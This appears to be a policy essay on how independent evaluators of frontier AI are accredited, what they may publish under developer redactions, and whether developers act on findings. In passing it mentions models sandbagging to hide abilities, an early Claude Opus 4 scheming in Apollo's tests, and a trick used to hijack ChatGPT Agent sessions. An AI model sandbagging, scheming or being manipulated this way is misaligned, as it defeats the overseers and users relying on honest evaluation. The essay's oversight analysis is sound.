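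California's agency must consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which will soon be hard to judge in some cases. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office on his website. Counting this as dependence may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, but allowing it means a verifier could rely on the developer's own model to find the developer's faults.

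CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but considers California's laws a step in the right direction. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the nation. But Virginia had already approved a law on a framework for independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

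### Britain's plan to start with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government could certify individual professionals, certify the methods they use, or accredit their firms. It chose to start with professionals because it considered the market too immature for the other two options.

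Its reasons also apply to frontier evaluators. Firms offer such varied services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write. Technical standards are still developing, and certifying a method too early might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

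A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, is doing the preparatory work. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of the information that assurance providers need. UKAS is a founding member. The government convened the group for an initial year, and it was in place by September 2026, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced an event to review progress. Professional registration is still some way off, and it will cover only the skills of individuals, who may work for a firm that depends on a developer's fees.

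### Government testers and peer review

A government can avoid accrediting private firms by testing models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already do this, and the European Commission can compel access to models. Government evaluators do not sell their services to developers, but they too can be incompetent or under political pressure, and few outsiders can see their tests. A government institute could address this by seeking accreditation itself, as many state laboratories in other fields do.

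Evaluators could also review one another's work, since they have the right skills and wouldn't need to wait for a law. Some of this already happens informally. Institutes run joint tests, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum have agreed on AEF-1. But AEF-1 relies on a checklist that evaluators complete about themselves, so it is closer to disclosure than to peer review.

Accountancy shows how peer review can fail. Before the PCAOB existed, large American accounting firms reviewed each other. Around a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and approved them. Reviewers who know their own firm will be reviewed next have a reason to be lenient. Frontier evaluators also share funders and friends, which makes harsh reviews even less likely.

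| Design | Who judges the evaluator | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style overseer | A nonprofit with government backing | Proposal | Needs new laws and scarce experts |
| California's verifiers | A state agency | Law signed; criteria due by January 2028 | No developer has to use them |
| UK plan | A future professional body, for individuals | Consortium doing preparatory work | Does not cover firms or methods |
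| Government testing | Usually only the government itself | In use, mostly by agreement with developers | Limited staff; political pressure |
| Peer review | Other evaluators | Informal | Reviewers may go easy on each other |

### Lessons from hiring tools, credit ratings and pollution

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require auditors to be accredited.

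*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), for which students examined the websites of 391 employers, found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025 the state's comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. Better auditors would not have solved this problem. A scheme also needs a clear duty to use auditors, which California's voluntary scheme lacks, and an agency that looks for companies that don't use them.

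Credit ratings show the danger of officially approving evaluators without properly scrutinising them. From 1975, American financial rules relied on ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised. The SEC had no formal criteria for recognition, and by the end of 2002 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Recognition had protected a few incumbents and made their ratings more valuable without making the ratings more accurate.

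*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence about what works, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who had to meet the state's requirements but often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Still, the result suggests that approving auditors matters less than who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

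### Accredit now or wait?

Buyers and regulators already have to choose evaluators whose competence they cannot judge. The British government found that the quality of AI assurance services was unclear, and that no existing certificate of competence came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. If one evaluator charges $400,000 for several weeks of work and another charges $20,000 for two days, a buyer who sees no difference in quality will choose the cheaper one.

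In most markets, customers eventually notice poor testing because a bad product gets through and costs them money. Under the example rule, however, poor testing helps the developer, which can hire the evaluator who finds the fewest flags. Accreditation would at least limit the developer's choice to evaluators who had met a minimum standard.

Those who prefer to wait can point out that nobody knows what minimum standard to set. Laboratories can prove their skill by measuring a sample whose contents the accreditation body knows. A comparable test for evaluators would be to assess a model with a hidden ability that the accreditation body knows about. But in similar sandbagging games run by Taylor and colleagues, even a skilled team misjudged most of the models. An accreditation body might therefore have to choose between accrediting nobody and endorsing poor results.

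The shortage of experts makes accreditation harder. The people best able to assess an evaluator mostly work for evaluators, so the first organisations to be accredited would probably help write the requirements. They could exclude newcomers without meaning to, because they would naturally regard their own methods as normal. A university group with a better method could then lose work to an established, accredited firm.

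Standards also change slowly. The last two editions of ISO/IEC 17020 came out fourteen years apart, and UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* says inspection bodies have three years to move to the new one. A rule about how to prompt a model would be out of date long before then. But 17020 could last so long because it covers how inspectors work and leaves the technical details to others.

### Conduct before methods

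A reasonable compromise is to accredit evaluators' conduct and record-keeping now, and their methods later. An accreditation body could ask whether an evaluator:

- keeps a complete record of every run, including those that gave an unwelcome result
- reports the model version, the access it had, the hours it worked and the attempts it allowed
- discloses its funding and staff ties, and refuses fees that depend on the result
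- protects its keys and any confidential material
- lets a second evaluator with the same access repeat part of the test

An assessor could check all of this without knowing the best way to draw out a model's hacking skills. They might pick three past evaluations at random, ask for the full logs and compare them with the published reports. Evaluators would remain free to improve their methods. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for lasting goals and changing practices.

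An evaluator could keep perfect records of a useless test, and the history of credit ratings shows that this is a real danger. When Congress gave the SEC power to inspect rating agencies in 2006, it barred the SEC from regulating their methods. A certificate for good conduct should therefore state that it does not cover the quality of the tests, and it should expire after a year or two. The accreditation body could add a method to the certificate once several evaluators, working separately, got similar results with it on the same model. Counting flags under fixed settings might qualify soon, but tests for sandbagging are a long way from qualifying.

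Accreditation for conduct could also be ready sooner, since ISO/IEC 17020 already exists and accreditation bodies know how to use it. Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, the deadline for California to publish its criteria, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to start before anyone holds a California designation.

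## What is published and whether developers act on it

Outsiders can check only what someone publishes, however competent the evaluator is. If a launch announcement includes only the result, such as 14 of 100 flags captured, an official has no way to check it. With the evaluator's full report and run record, the official could recount the flags and judge how much effort went into the testing.

Most frontier developers describe their own safety tests in a model report, which helps outsiders review the methods, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two ways an outside evaluator's findings can reach the public. The evaluator may publish them after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the text, or the company may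 summarise them itself. A company that writes the summary also decides which findings are important enough to include.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model.

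METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can examine one part of the evidence, an index that combines benchmark scores. Using this index, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index therefore supports some acceleration, but a reader could reasonably doubt that the rate has doubled.

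METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that the index was METR's main evidence.

Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. OpenAI removed some details from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment may have lost more to redaction because it dealt with the speed of research, which greatly interests competitors.

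### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

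METR criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the research itself.

That danger was central to METR's November review of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

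Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. Only someone who had seen both versions could notice the difference. Even so, METR's doubts concerned the early warning threshold, not Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, according to its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz.

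Information from employees is harder to publish, because Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. This protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled the testing team, and there is no written record of it, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

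Apollo has already used its freedom to criticise the arrangement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

| Assessment | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
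|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from staff | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

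The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because some dangers arise before release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over redactions there. OpenAI's managers therefore cannot keep the evidence to themselves, but the public still has to trust the committee to act on it.

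### Published evidence or verified claims?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should investigate those questions as scientists would, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

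Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Apollo Research proposes instead that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This makes it easier to tell whether an assessment has answered its question, and a company cannot easily change the meaning of a precise claim later. METR's review of the "factor of 2" shows how useful a precise claim can be. But a company that chooses its own claims can avoid the subjects where it expects to do badly. The two approaches work well together if evaluators are allowed to add their own questions and publish the evidence for their answers.

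Redaction is the bigger obstacle to Cotra's proposal. Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published the Anthropic assessment without most of its best evidence. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, and notes that even the Hugging Face report, which came fairly close, left out the investigators' prompts and code.

### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping safety evidence secret. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for a working method of bypassing safeguards or for details of a biological test. The second is partly about profit, but publishing a company's research methods could also make everyone less safe if it helped rivals build powerful models sooner.

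Members of the British Parliament have challenged this reasoning. In November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the redacted information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

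Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request seems reasonable. White had objected that the information would help competitors, but it would not if the parliamentary committee kept it secret. The remaining risk is a leak, which the committee could reduce by reading the report in a secure room. The committee may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, but it could appoint an expert adviser.

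### When to accept a conclusion without the evidence

People often accept conclusions without seeing the evidence, as when a patient trusts a doctor's reading of a scan. How far they should do so depends on how likely the expert would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. One evaluator would call 90% of safe models safe, but also 60% of dangerous ones. If that evaluator calls the model safe, the chance that it is safe rises only to

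0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If another evaluator makes that mistake with only 10% of dangerous models, the chance rises to 90%. Readers do not know these error rates, but they can look for evidence of them. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence even where it agreed with the conclusion, which is a reason to think its error rate is closer to the second evaluator's.

Evaluators should also be able to describe what has been redacted, because the effect on readers depends on what is missing. Removing an example from a well-supported argument does little harm, but without the main evidence readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator that has seen both versions can also judge whether the redactions were justified. METR did this for an Anthropic report in 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not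 judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its February report.

A company's agreement with a finding is useful evidence only if the finding is unwelcome to it. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress might please investors even as it alarmed politicians.

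It seems reasonable to accept the conclusion of METR's November assessment that research at Anthropic has accelerated, because the published index also suggests this. Readers should treat the figure of two as less certain, as METR does. Stronger conclusions, such as that a model is safe enough to release, should require at least a second expert group to examine the hidden evidence. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes a case where this would help. Anthropic wrote that its most direct evidence that people, not AI, had made certain research advances was also the evidence it could "least" substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

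### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, attempts to count how often developers respond to published findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

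A minority of these were warnings that a company needed to answer. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the adverse ones, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

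The 86% can include findings that companies did not ignore. A company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no adequate response. It might have a good reason for silence, since describing a repaired safeguard can help attackers find another weakness. It might also have known about the problem already, or have concluded that the evaluator was wrong.

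The choice of reports may bias the figure in either direction. If a developer quickly repairs a fault that an evaluator found before release, the finding may stay confidential and go uncounted, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. But a company can also leave an embarrassing finding unpublished and do nothing about it. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether companies acted, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

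### Fixes and delays

Some developers have said publicly how they responded to evaluators' findings. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the AI could take over the agent's session in about half of all attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The same year, Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because the British and American institutes had found a way around them.

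A finding can also lead a developer to correct a document. For example, after METR criticised the February Risk Report, Anthropic prepared changes to it.

It is less clear whether Apollo's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 led to improvements in the model. The released version schemed less in some of Apollo's tests, but developers usually keep training their models before release, so the improvement might have happened anyway.

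OpenAI credited its two outside testing partners with identifying the incidents it reported in August. That acknowledgement alone does not count as a fix under the Belfer definition, which also requires a company to describe a specific measure it took in response.

Delays are harder to trace to an outside finding. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had postponed its next big training run until at least January 2027. A question recorded in the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) also mentions Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, though the minister's answer does not discuss it. METR's November assessment may have contributed to these decisions, but Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, while METR was still working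 on the assessment.

### What other industries add

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them, and those industries offer several examples of such procedures.

Some oversight systems set a deadline for responding to findings. When inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) find faults in a drug factory, the company normally has 15 working days to respond if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding on a public warning letter. A deadline can help even when the investigator can only make recommendations, as with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The US transportation secretary must answer recommendations addressed to the department in writing within 90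 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the board publishes its view of the response.

AI evaluators could copy much of this without a new law. A contract could give the developer 15 working days to accept a finding, dispute it or explain why it will not act. The contract could also let the evaluator publish the reply, or report that there was none. Researchers could then count responses much more easily.

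Other industries also check the repair. The FDA, for example, often reinspects a factory before closing a case. Under the example rule, suppose a model captures 22 flags and the developer announces a fix. The evaluator should retest the model on 100 new exercises, because the developer could have trained it to refuse the old ones. If the fix did nothing and the model's true rate was 22%, the model would still have about a 37% chance of scoring 20 or less. The evaluator should therefore also ask what the developer changed and test whether that change explains the lower score.

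Financial audit offers a way to keep findings confidential while still pressing firms to act on them. When the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, criticises an accounting firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not dealt with the problem by then. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. A similar delay for AI would give a developer time to repair a safeguard before attackers learned how to defeat it. The period would probably have to be much shorter than a year, since a model may be obsolete by then. If anyone can download the model's weights, a complete fix may not be possible.

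The strongest power is to stop the activity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and a British workplace inspector can ban dangerous work immediately. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market. METR and Apollo have no such power, and giving a private evaluator a veto over releases would raise the question of who could overrule its mistakes. It would be safer to let evaluators report urgent findings directly to a regulator, which could order a short pause while a second team checked them.

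Regulators with such powers can still act late. American authorities did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX until March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people and many other countries had banned it. A power to stop a model would work better with a trigger agreed in advance, such as a confirmed score above the limit in the example rule. Officials could then use the power without waiting for an accident to justify it.
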